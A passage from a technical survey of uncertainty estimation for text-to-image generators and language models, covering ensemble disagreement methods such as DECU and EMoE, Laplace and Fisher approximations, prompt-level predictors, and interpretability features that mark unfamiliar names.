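The paper's example of a failure, the video of Albert Einstein, suggests that a model can behave differently. If every request for a video of Jeff produces one of Einstein, $h(x \mid z)$ may be no higher than for a person the model knows well.

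No measure of dispersion can reveal such a consistent mistake, and changing the prompt may not help either. A clarification will probably specify Jeff Einstein's clothes or the time of day and leave the name unchanged. A paraphrase keeps the name by design. If a model extends its own examples, the same mistake can appear in the new ones. A detailed description of Jeff's face might prevent the error, but the user has to know to include one.

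Zhang and colleagues selected five reading questions that six language models had all understood in the same way, and sampled 500 answers to each question from each model. On one question, the small model Qwen2 1.5B chose the same wrong option all 500 times, so its accuracy and entropy were both zero. On another, Llama 3 8B was right 24.8% of the time with an entropy of 1.76 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options. An entropy score would therefore flag Llama's answers but miss Qwen's consistent errors.

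Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot detect such consistent errors. They still include them among the wrong answers when calculating its AUROC of 79.0%. Because semantic entropy nonetheless did better than methods that could in principle catch other kinds of error, they conclude that arbitrary errors make up a large share of the mistakes in their tests. That conclusion is reasonable for factual questions and the language models of the time. It may not hold for image and video generators, since 2XDM found less variation for unfamiliar microscopy prompts than for ordinary ones.

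An error that one model makes consistently may not appear in another model trained on different data or from a different random start. If the second model doesn't turn Jeff into Albert, comparing the two would expose the mistake.

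## Disagreement between models given the same prompt

Two models that were each trained on thousands of zebra images will draw much the same animal when prompted for a zebra, because those images tightly constrain the output. If a subject was rare or absent in training, the output depends more on accidents such as the random starting weights and which images happened to be included, so models that differ in these will tend to draw different things. Their disagreement is a sign that the training data did not determine what to draw, which is one meaning of missing knowledge.

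Disagreement between models given the same prompt is the between-model variance in decomposition (a). Researchers estimate it with an ensemble, a group of models that perform the same task. In *Seeing the Unseen* (the original title of the EMoE paper), Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) justify this with an idealised case. If the models are independent random draws from all models plausible given the training data, the variance among them approaches the true variance as the number of models grows. They acknowledge that their own models are not such draws, so the argument is a reason why disagreement might work as a measure of uncertainty, but not proof that it does.

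### Holding the initial noise fixed

*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) illustrates how drastically the initial noise can change the image for a single prompt. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some initial noises lead to images that match the prompt even when the sampler enforces it weakly, while others lead to images that match it poorly even under strong enforcement. Two identical models will therefore produce different images if they start from different noise.

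To separate the two effects, let $m_i$ be what model $i$ computes from a prompt and an initial noise $z_T$. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_{i,z_T}(m_i) = \mathbb{E}_{z_T}\left[\mathrm{Var}_i(m_i \mid z_T)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{z_T}\left(\mathbb{E}_i[m_i \mid z_T]\right)$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement between models that start from the same noise. The second is the variation that comes from changing the noise. Giving every model the same noise keeps this variation out of the measurement.

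Fixing the noise also changes what counts as disagreement. Suppose one model turns noise A into a black cat and noise B into a white one, and another model does the reverse. Both draw black and white cats equally often, so the mutual information in decomposition (b) is zero, but with the noise fixed they disagree every time. But unlike a comparison of average brightness, a comparison with fixed noise can distinguish a model that draws black and white cats from one that draws only grey cats. Fixing the noise is most informative if the models turn the same noise into similar images when both have learned the subject. Models derived from the same model probably do this better than unrelated ones.

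### Five models that differ in one layer

*Risk-Aware Image Generation by Estimating and Propagating Uncertainty*, a workshop paper from the 2023 machine learning conference ICML, tracks uncertainty from the input through the compressed image to the output and marks uncertain regions of the image. The method also searches for less uncertain prompts, which could make the output more reliable, but the search could also move towards a prompt for something easier.

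In *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, Berry, Brando and Meger (2024) introduced an ensemble method called DECU. The prompt is a class label, such as "bullfrog", instead of a sentence. Training five complete diffusion models would have taken a lot of computation, so they trained five versions of only the layer that turns a label into a vector. Each version has 512,000 parameters, compared with 456 million for the whole model. They took the rest of the network from an existing ImageNet model and kept it frozen. The five versions started from different random weights and learned from different selections of images. Each took a week to train on one A100 graphics processor.

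To generate an image, DECU lets one randomly chosen version denoise up to a branching point, from which all five continue separately. The score estimates the mutual information between the output of the next step and the choice of version. There is usually no exact formula for this, so DECU uses the distances between pairs of outputs:

$$\hat{I} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

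Here $M$ is the number of versions and $\mu_i$ is the compressed image that version $i$ predicts. If all five predictions agree, every exponential is 1 and the score is 0. If they are all far apart, only the terms with $i = j$ remain and the score is $\ln 5$, or 1.609. The score can't go higher, so it can't distinguish strong disagreement from even stronger disagreement.

The scores rise towards this ceiling as the five branches continue, so DECU measures them immediately after branching. In the main test, the branches split just before the last of 200 denoising steps, when the image was almost finished. Each label's score was an average over eight initial noises.

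For that test, the researchers trained each version on one image for each of 100 labels, ten for each of another 100, a hundred for each of another 100, and all the images, about 1,300 per label, for the remaining 700. Average uncertainty was lower for labels with more images. When the five versions generated complete images separately from the same noise, the average structural similarity of the results (1 means identical) was 0.36 for labels with one training image, 0.37 for those with ten, 0.41 for those with a hundred and 0.51 for the rest.

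This is good evidence that disagreement can reflect missing knowledge, because the researchers controlled how many examples each version was trained on. But the frozen network had already learned from all of ImageNet, including images for the rare labels. It had already learned what a whiskey jug looks like, so the versions lacked only the connection between the label and the picture. For the rarest labels, each version was also trained on its own randomly chosen image, which made some disagreement likely. A politician who is missing from every model's training data is a harder case.

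### Four public checkpoints in one network

EMoE (Epistemic Mixture of Experts) applies the idea to text prompts and needs no training. A mixture of experts is a network with several versions of some layers (the experts) and a router that sets the weight of each. Berry and colleagues built theirs from four publicly available checkpoints, or saved models, in the Stable Diffusion 1 family. Realistic Vision specialises in photographs, DreamShaper in fantasy art, and two Dreamlike models in anime and concept art. To avoid picking models that suited the method, the researchers started from the standard example in SegMoE, a program for joining checkpoints, and increased the number of experts from two to four.

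The router needs no training either. It compares the prompt's vector with vectors for written descriptions of what each expert does well and badly, and gives more weight to better matches. Normally the network mixes the outputs of the two best-matching experts, which hides any disagreement between them. EMoE postpones this mixing:

1. A text encoder shared by all the experts turns the prompt into vectors, and the program draws one initial noise.
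2. At the first cross-attention layer, each expert processes the same noise and prompt separately. This creates four paths.
3. Each path continues through the first half of the network. In the later layers, every path uses the usual mixture of experts.
4. At the mid-block, the narrowest part of the network, each path has an array of 1280 × 8 × 8 values, or 81,920 in total. The program computes the variance of each value across the four paths and averages these variances.

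In symbols, with $M$ paths, $D$ values per path and $\bar{m}_d$ for the average of value $d$ over the paths, the score is

$$U(c; z_T) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(m_{i,d} - \bar{m}_d\right)^2$$

The score is ready halfway through the first denoising step, so a system could stop there if it is too high.

Because of the mixing in step 3, EMoE compares paths that differ directly only in one attention layer, not four complete models. Everything after that layer processes them in the same way. The score therefore measures how much the mid-block changes when one expert's layer replaces another's. If the experts' knowledge differs mainly in later layers, EMoE could miss the difference.

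Disagreement can also come from the models' four specialities. A photography model and an anime model should disagree about how to draw a woman in a café, even if both have learned exactly what the prompt means. This difference in style is probably larger for portraits than for, say, a plain wall, so it could affect which prompts rank as most uncertain. A difference that was equally large for every prompt would not affect the ranking.

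Berry and colleagues also tried measuring the variance elsewhere. The values just before the mid-block worked about as well, but the compressed image at the end of the step worked worse. After one step that image is still nearly all noise, which may explain the worse result.

### Two experts and three values

Suppose there are only two experts and the mid-block has only three values. For one prompt and initial noise, expert 1 gives (2, 0, 5) and expert 2 gives (4, 0, 1). The averages are (3, 0, 3), and the variances are 1, 0 and 4. The score is the mean of the variances, 5/3 or about 1.67. Most of it comes from the third value, where the experts differ most.

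Suppose that expert 2 is a copy of expert 1 but starts from different noise, which changes its values to (5, −3, 5). The variances are 2.25, 2.25 and 0, and the score is 1.5. Two identical experts would appear to disagree almost as much as two different ones, so both experts have to start from the same noise.

The score also depends on the size of the values. Doubling all the numbers in the original example raises the score from 1.67 to 6.67, although the experts disagree just as much in relative terms. A prompt that merely produces larger values in the mid-block will therefore score as more uncertain. Dividing by the average squared size of the values would correct for this.

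### A small effect on English captions

To test EMoE on ordinary prompts, Berry and colleagues used it to score the uncertainty of 40,000 English captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They divided the captions into quarters by score and generated images for each quarter. Image Reward reflects human preferences, and the aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt.

| Uncertainty | CLIP score | Image Reward | Aesthetic score | Words per prompt |
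|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 31.578 | 0.292 | 5.763 | 10.58 |
| Second quarter | 31.546 | 0.290 | 5.744 | 10.47 |
| Third quarter | 31.405 | 0.273 | 5.733 | 10.43 |
| Highest quarter | 31.217 | 0.266 | 5.682 | 10.34 |

Every metric falls as uncertainty rises, but the mean CLIP score falls by only 0.36 points from the lowest quarter of uncertainty to the highest. With so many prompts, even a small trend is statistically significant, and the reported p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

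Berry and colleagues also report standardised effect sizes of up to 1.18 between neighbouring quarters, which they call very large. They appear to have divided each difference by a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the scores of individual images varied that little, a trend across 40,000 prompts would give a far smaller p-value than the one reported, which is consistent with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the standard deviation is about 3, the lowest and highest quarters differ by about 0.12 standard deviations, and a random image from the lowest quarter would have a higher CLIP score than one from the highest about 53% of the time.

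Berry and colleagues attribute the small differences to the COCO prompts, which describe the kind of scene that all the experts are familiar with. This is plausible, since a measure of missing knowledge should be low when little is missing. But it also means the experiment provides little evidence about whether EMoE can warn a user about a bad prompt.

Prompt length is a possible confounder. Prompts in the lowest quarter were about 1.2 characters longer than those in the highest, or 0.09 standard deviations. This difference is almost as large as the effect on CLIP scores estimated above, though Berry and colleagues call length a secondary characteristic.

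The trend was somewhat stronger on 10,000 captions from CC3M, a set of web images, where the CLIP score fell from 30.07 to 29.57 and Image Reward from −0.05 to −0.26. The trend was less consistent with two or three experts instead of four. Averaged over the possible combinations, the lowest quarter then had a lower CLIP score than the second.

### Finnish prompts and the word "pizza"

The result is much clearer when the model cannot process most of the prompt. For the teddy bear prompt, the uncertainty was 0.38 in English and 0.83 in Finnish. EMoE separated Finnish from English prompts with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with only 0.571 for DECU and 0.543 for the entropy of the router's weights. This entropy is high when no expert's description matches the prompt much better than the others. Its low AUROC is unsurprising, because a prompt can match one description well even if none of the experts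 can generate the requested image.

A program that recognises languages would beat all three, so the AUROC matters only if the score reflects how poorly the model handles a prompt. The best evidence that it does comes from prompts containing "pizza", which is the same word in both languages. Of the Finnish prompts with this word, 46.67% were in the quarter with the lowest uncertainty, compared with 21.54% of the English ones. Both figures would be about 25% if the word made no difference. The images for the Finnish pizza prompts also matched their text better than those for random Finnish prompts. EMoE's score therefore depends on more than Finnish spelling.

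The same finding suggests how the score could mislead. One of the Finnish prompts describes a person cutting a square pizza with a big knife. If the experts all recognised only the word "pizza", they might agree on a round one on a plate. The uncertainty would then be low even though the image lacked the square shape, the person and the knife.

Length also matters more in Finnish. Prompts in the lowest quarter averaged 54.9 characters and those in the highest averaged 48.0, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Berry and colleagues originally suggested that longer prompts make the model more confident even in an unfamiliar language. That would be worrying, since extra words help only if the model understands them. A more favourable explanation is that longer prompts are more likely to contain a familiar word such as "pizza".

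They then translated 1,000 prompts into 23 more languages. Across all 25 languages, average uncertainty had a correlation of −0.79 with the average CLIP score. The May 2026 revision adds a correlation of −0.73 with Image Reward. Languages with more native speakers tended to have lower uncertainty and better images, and European languages generally did better than others.

These correlations are between 25 averages, so they don't show how well the score works for a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the differences between them and leaves the difference between languages. By the same calculation as before, the correlation between uncertainty and CLIP score across individual English prompts is only about −0.04. EMoE looks useful for finding which languages a generator handles badly, but much less useful for predicting which of two English prompts will fail.

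### Plausible variations of one model

An ensemble doesn't have to consist of models that somebody has trained. Jazbec and colleagues obtain theirs by slightly changing the weights of one model, using the Laplace approximation. If a small change to a weight makes the training loss much worse, the data have narrowed that weight down. If the loss hardly changes, many values are plausible. The approximation describes the plausible weights by a bell curve centred on the trained weights $\hat{\theta}$:

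$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\left(\hat{\theta},\, H^{-1}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the loss, so a flatter loss gives a wider curve. Computing this for a whole diffusion model is impractical, so Jazbec and colleagues apply it only to the last layer, which has about 14,000 of the 421 million weights in one of their models.

They turn the images from their five sets of weights into CLIP vectors. If $v_k$ is the variance of the $k$-th number in these vectors, the score is the entropy of a bell curve over image features:

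$$u(z_T) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \ln\left(2\pi e\,(v_k + \sigma^2)\right)$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ is small and the same for every image, so only differences between the images raise the score. The paper calls this comparison of CLIP features a semantic likelihood.

The filtering test on ImageNet used FID to evaluate the remaining images. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. For the UViT model, the FID was 9.46 after discarding images at random and 7.89 after discarding the most uncertain ones. BayesDiff, an earlier method that uses the same approximation but a pixel-based score, reached 9.16. Filtering by uncertainty also reduced variety slightly, because some classes had higher average uncertainty and lost more of their images. The uncertainty score therefore depends partly on the condition as well as on the individual image.

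*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* criticises the restriction to the last layer, since a model's uncertainty may originate in earlier layers. Its method, FLARE, draws a random subset of weights from the whole network. It uses Fisher information to estimate how tightly the training data constrain these weights. Fisher information here measures how strongly the model's predictions on the training data respond to each weight. Under certain conditions on the network, the approximation error falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of weights drawn.

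FLARE keeps all the sampling noise fixed and adds up the effect of uncertain weights at each denoising step:

$$\Sigma_{t-1} = a_t^2\,\Sigma_t + b_t^2\,J_t\,\Sigma_\theta\,J_t^\top$$

$\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the partly denoised output due to uncertainty about the weights, and $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the weights. $J_t$ describes how the network's noise prediction changes with each weight, while $a_t$ and $b_t$ are constants of the sampler. The first term carries over the uncertainty from earlier steps, and the second adds the uncertainty from the current step. The final score is the sum of the variances of the output values.

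The recursion ignores how the network responds when its input has changed. Two plausible models may diverge early and then come back together, because later steps can correct earlier differences. In the extreme case of a single training image, a well-trained model will end up at that image from almost anywhere. The recursion would still enlarge the early differences, since $a_t$ is greater than 1. FLARE can therefore assign high uncertainty to an output on which the plausible models agree.

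FLARE nevertheless did well on three kinds of artificial time series. After each method discarded the samples it rated most uncertain, a classifier was used to distinguish the remaining ones from training data. On sine waves, filtering with FLARE removed 93% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, compared with 47% for the last-layer method and 13% for BayesDiff. On waves with a changing frequency, the figures were 74%, 59% and 42%, respectively. On damped waves, last-layer filtering made the generated samples easier to distinguish from training data, while FLARE removed 85% of the advantage according to the results table, or 76% according to the text.

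None of these tests involved images, which the paper leaves to future work. Jazbec and colleagues' results suggest that the last layer can be enough to detect some flawed images, at least when comparing CLIP features. It is still unclear whether FLARE would detect them better. A sum of variances over output values would also be large for images of a zebra that differ only in that the stripes have swapped places.

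### From one seed to a prompt

The Laplace and Fisher methods score the output from one particular noise, often called a seed because a single number fixes it. To score a prompt, one would average over many seeds:

$$U(c) = \mathbb{E}_{z_T}\left[u(c, z_T)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u\left(c, z_T^{(k)}\right)$$

The number of seeds $K$ needed depends on how much the score varies between seeds compared with how much the true averages vary between prompts. If the two standard deviations are equal, chance accounts for half of the variance in a ranking based on one seed and about 11% with eight seeds.

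EMoE has the same problem, because it draws only one initial noise per prompt. Some of the difference between two prompts' scores therefore comes from the initial noise. This may have weakened the results on English captions, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. If half the variance in the scores is due to the initial noise, removing that variance would raise a correlation of 0.04 only to about 0.06.

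Averaging over eight seeds takes relatively little compute with EMoE, which needs 32 passes through half of the network when it has four paths. The method of Jazbec and colleagues needs 300 full passes per seed, counting the original image, or 2,400 for eight seeds. They found that one extra image with 25 denoising steps works nearly as well as five with 50 steps, which would reduce the total to 600.

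DECU's average over eight noises shows that this approach can reveal rare class labels. Jazbec and colleagues also averaged their scores by class, over about 12 images per class, and found that the averages differed considerably. They suggest that such averages could identify conditions likely to give poor images, but leave that for future work. Apparently nobody has tested averaged Laplace or Fisher scores on text prompts. A good test would first check whether the prompts rank in the same order with a second set of seeds, and then whether people find more errors in images from high-scoring prompts.

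### When every checkpoint makes the same mistake

Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between models. Suppose that the right value is $m^*$ and that model $i$ gives

$$m_i = m^* + s + e_i$$

where $s$ is an error common to all the models and $e_i$ is the model's own error. The variance across models depends only on $e_i$, because $m^*$ and $s$ are the same for all of them. If four checkpoints all turn Jeff Einstein into Albert, $s$ is large but the variance may be close to zero.

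The experts in EMoE are likely to share errors. Their checkpoints derive from the same earlier model, so they retain much of what it learned and many of its gaps. They also share a text encoder by design. If the encoder gives two different names nearly the same vectors, no expert can reliably tell them apart. Shared errors are even more likely with the Laplace and Fisher methods, because all their variations stay close to a single trained model.

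Berry and colleagues respond by testing an even more closely related group, Stable Diffusion versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. On the 40,000 English captions, the CLIP score again fell as uncertainty rose. They conclude that EMoE can detect uncertainty even when the experts are very similar, but concede that this may not always be true.

The experiment addresses the concern that similar models might never disagree. It doesn't address mistakes the models share, because a prompt on which all four versions made the same error would have counted as certain. A small trend in average CLIP scores can appear even if there are many such prompts.

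The Finnish results are somewhat more reassuring. Probably none of the four experts handles Finnish well, yet they disagreed more on Finnish prompts than on English ones. A gap shared by all the models can therefore still show up as disagreement if each responds to the unfamiliar words differently. The gap is harder to detect with a name like Jeff Einstein, because the models may all default to the same familiar person.

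DECU's design could test this directly, but its published datasets don't allow it. The supplement describes a dataset that withheld whole groups of related labels from some of the five versions, but each label was still shown to at least two. Withholding a label from all five would show whether they disagree about something none of them has learned. For text prompts, one could collect names that several generators are known to confuse with more famous ones and check whether uncertainty is higher for these than for names the generators get right.

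Unrelated models, trained on different data with different text encoders, would be more likely to expose such mistakes. But they are the hardest to compare the way EMoE does, because their internal values don't correspond and the same initial noise may lead them to quite different images of a subject they have both learned. One would have to generate several finished images with each model and compare what the images show.

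## Signals available before anything is generated

Scoring a prompt before the generator produces anything would be much easier than generating several finished images with several models. Researchers have mainly tried this with language models. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the uncertainty of a query from the uncertainty of a particular answer and proposes a score for queries that needs neither training nor a generated answer.

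### The best score a prompt allows

Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, define what such a score should estimate. Let $r$ be the unreliability of an output, which is 0 if the output is right and 1 if it is wrong. The best score is the expected unreliability given the prompt:

$$u^*(c) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c]$$

"Best" here means the smallest average squared error. For any other score $u(c)$, the error has two parts:

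$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - u(c))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid c)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(u^*(c) - u(c))^2\right]$$

A better score can shrink the last term to zero. The first term on the right comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt, so no score computed from the prompt alone can reduce it.

Suppose an image generator draws a camel correctly nine times in ten, but a certain politician only five times in ten. The best uncertainty scores based on the prompt are the error rates, 0.1 for the camel and 0.5 for the politician. With ten images of each, all ten portraits of the politician get 0.5, although only five are wrong. The 14 right and 6 wrong images form 84 pairs of one right and one wrong image. The wrong image has the higher score in 45 pairs, the same score in 34, and the lower score in 5. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 62/84, or about 0.74, which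 is the highest any score based on the prompt could reach.

A measure of condition uncertainty should describe the prompt and not one image, so this is not a flaw. But it makes AUROCs hard to compare across studies. Zhu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so the same question could get both right and wrong answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* instead evaluates the answer that a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Each question then has one fixed answer, so a perfect score could reach an AUROC of 1.

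Zhu and colleagues also derive how much accuracy an estimator loses by stopping before the answer is complete. The loss is the expected sum of the squared changes that the missing tokens would have caused in an ideal estimate of $r$ updated after every token. A score based on the prompt is computed before any tokens are generated, so its loss includes all of these changes. In the camel example, where the finished image determines whether it is right, the loss is 0.17, the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5.

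A predictor given only the words of the prompt has to learn from examples what the model can answer. The model's internal state after processing the prompt may already contain some of that information. The model computes this state from the prompt, so the state adds nothing in principle, but using it as input can make the prediction much easier to learn.

### Imitating a score that needs an answer

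MetaUE, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, reads only the words. It learns to predict another uncertainty score, called Logit Magnitude, in three steps:

1. The language model starts to answer each training prompt, and a program records its logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.
2. The program combines the largest positive logits for each token into one magnitude and averages the highest magnitudes in the answer. It can stop the answer early if the set of highest tokens has not changed for a while.
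3. A frozen text encoder $\phi$ turns the prompt into a vector, and a small two-layer network $g$ learns to predict the score $s$ from it.

The network minimises the squared error over the $n$ training prompts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(\phi(c_i)) - s_i\right)^2$$

For a new prompt, MetaUE runs only the encoder and the small network, and doesn't need the language model at all.

Higher logits count as more uncertainty, although one would expect them to accompany confident predictions. Zhu and colleagues argue that tokens with high logits influence the answer most. That is a reason to pay attention to those tokens, but it doesn't explain why answers with higher logits would more often be wrong.

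MetaUE was tested on three sets of questions about a supplied text: CoQA (conversations about a passage), NewsQA (news articles) and emrQA (clinical notes). On NewsQA with Qwen3.5-4B, MetaUE detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.750 for Logit Magnitude itself and 0.761 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers. Because the prompt includes the text containing the answer, these tests mostly measure how hard the text is to use and reveal little about missing knowledge.

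MetaUE did better than sampling on the clinical notes, with an AUROC of at least 0.717 against 0.667 for semantic entropy. One likely reason is that MetaUE trained on about 320,000 questions from the same collection and could learn which kinds tend to get wrong answers, whereas semantic entropy involves no training on that collection.

MetaUE also reproduces the mistakes of the uncertainty score it is trained to imitate. For Llama 3 on the clinical notes, one such score, Logit Magnitude, did worse than a competing score, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits. Training on labels for right and wrong answers gave better results than training on any of the uncertainty scores. MetaUE's main advantage is that its training loss doesn't need these labels, although Zhu and colleagues needed some to choose its settings by AUROC on a validation set.

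### Predicting the spread of answers

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts a distribution of answer meanings, rather than a single number, from the language model's internal state.

For each of 4,000 training questions, the language model writes 32 answers, and an embedding model turns each answer into a vector $v$ that represents its meaning. A small student network receives the vector $h$ that the language model has computed at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything. The student learns to predict where the answer vectors will fall, as a mixture of several bell curves:

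$$q(v \mid h) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal{N}\left(v;\, \mu_k(h),\, \Sigma_k(h)\right)$$

Each bell curve has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\Sigma_k$, and the student computes all of them from $h$. Training makes the 32 real answer vectors as probable as possible under this mixture. The uncertainty score is a type of entropy that the program can calculate exactly for such a mixture, without drawing samples:

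$$H_2 = -\ln \int q(v \mid h)^2\,dv$$

A mixture can represent prompts with distinct readings better than the single peak that Mei and colleagues fitted to their videos. If the answers about a bat form two equally large, equally tight groups that are far apart, the student can fit one bell curve to each. The integral is then half its value for a single group of the same tightness, so $H_2$ rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

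Phillips and colleagues tested seven language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad exam that requires more reasoning. They used the scores to predict whether a single answer, sampled at a low temperature, was wrong. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state.

| Method | What it needs for a new prompt | TriviaQA | MMLU |
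|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 answers | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the answer vectors | 32 answers | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic self-distillation | Internal state | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | Internal state | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | Internal state | 0.771 | 0.679 |

The student scores almost 10 points below semantic entropy on TriviaQA and 4 points below it on MMLU. Both probes also beat the student, though they use the same kind of internal state. That state must therefore contain useful information that the student doesn't extract, perhaps because the spread of the answer vectors is itself a weak predictor of errors.

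On TriviaQA, the student nevertheless beat the spread it was trained to imitate for four of the seven models. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the student may catch some consistent mistakes that sampling misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the spread is zero, but the student has no access to those answers and may predict a wide spread because similar questions led to varied ones. This works only because the student is imperfect, since a perfect imitation would also give the repeated mistake a score of zero.

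The predicted distribution can also be used to score a finished answer by how probable its meaning is. On TriviaQA, this score distinguished a model's answer from a random answer to another question with AUROCs between 0.895 and 0.989, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.557 to 0.616. The student learned roughly what an answer to the question should look like, but very little about which answer was correct.

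Like other measures of dispersion, $H_2$ mixes ambiguity with missing knowledge. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, an underspecified prompt had a higher $H_2$ than a precise one.

### Hard topics or missing knowledge

A predictor trained on many questions may learn that a model often gets history questions wrong, without learning whether the model can answer a particular one. MetaUE's results on a new language model suggest something like this. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on scores from Gemma 4 4B and applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, its AUROCs on the three collections were between 0.705 and 0.723, only slightly below the 0.717 to 0.733 it reached when trained on Qwen's own scores.

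They present this as a strength, and it saves work, but it also means that most of what MetaUE learned was about the questions and would apply to either model. The transfer from Qwen to Gemma was less successful, with AUROCs of 0.576 to 0.675 against 0.617 to 0.719. The predictors that Poesina and colleagues trained on people's ratings of images lost much of their accuracy when applied to the other generator, so predictions about image prompts may depend more on the generator.

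Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a model's correctness can be predicted without any access to the model. They gave each question to a separate encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on the encoder's output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets.

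The highest value came from ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama's accuracy varies strongly by subject. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different subjects, the small encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe of Llama's own internal state fell less, from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the encoder grew from 6 to 13 points.

Seo and colleagues treat the lead as the part that reflects the model's own knowledge. This is a rough estimate, because AUROCs aren't additive and there is less room for improvement near 1. Information about subjects also isn't always a shortcut. If a model has learned less history, a high uncertainty score for history questions is justified, though it doesn't show which ones the model would get right.

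Asking Llama for a one-word answer and reading the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first word was more robust. On ParaRel with separate subjects, this reached 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the probe and 0.76 for the two combined. The model has computed these probabilities by the time it finishes reading the prompt, so they are also available before any answer.

### Features that mark unfamiliar names

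Interpretability researchers look inside a model for a direct representation of missing knowledge. A language model represents each token as a long vector, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many each respond to one recognisable thing.

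In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to how much a model can recall about a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

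Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best worked for all four types of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" but not on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", and its counterpart was active only on the misspelling. The features for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They were clearest in the middle layers, well before the model generates its first word.

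In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues excluded questions that a Gemma chat model refused to answer and looked for features that predicted mistakes in its answers to the rest. The best feature, measured before the answer began, reached an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation.

These results are correlations. A feature could be more active on rare names because their spellings are unusual, even if the feature has no effect on whether the model answers.

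### Turning the features up and down

To test whether a feature has an effect, researchers add a multiple of its direction $d$ to the hidden state $h$ while the model reads the prompt, a technique called steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

When Ferrando and colleagues increased the feature for unknown names, the smaller Gemma 2 model refused almost all of 100 questions. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Increasing the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. They used ten random features as a comparison.

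The feature for unknown names also weakened attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally retrieve facts about it. This is good evidence that the feature influences both recall and refusal. However, the researchers had to add a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, so the feature may play a smaller role at its natural strength.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default. Features for familiar names and answers suppress that group, so the model can reply. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers turned on the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport.

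Turning on the features for unknown names was not enough to make Haiku refuse a question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

In their most important example for condition uncertainty, Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku refused instead.

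The model can therefore recognize a name without knowing the answer. An uncertainty score based on these features would be too low for the Karpathy question, and could be too low for Jeff Einstein if the surname alone activated them. Because these features also help suppress refusals, the model gives no warning of the mistakes they cause.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) separates familiarity from refusal more clearly. Steering a middle layer of a language model towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way lowered refusals for real but unknown names from 81% to zero. Steering along a different direction in a later layer lowered refusals for the unknown names from 81% to 40% without changing the measured familiarity. A refusal rate is therefore not a reliable substitute for the internal measure of familiarity,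 since it can change while that measure stays the same.

### Probes before the first word

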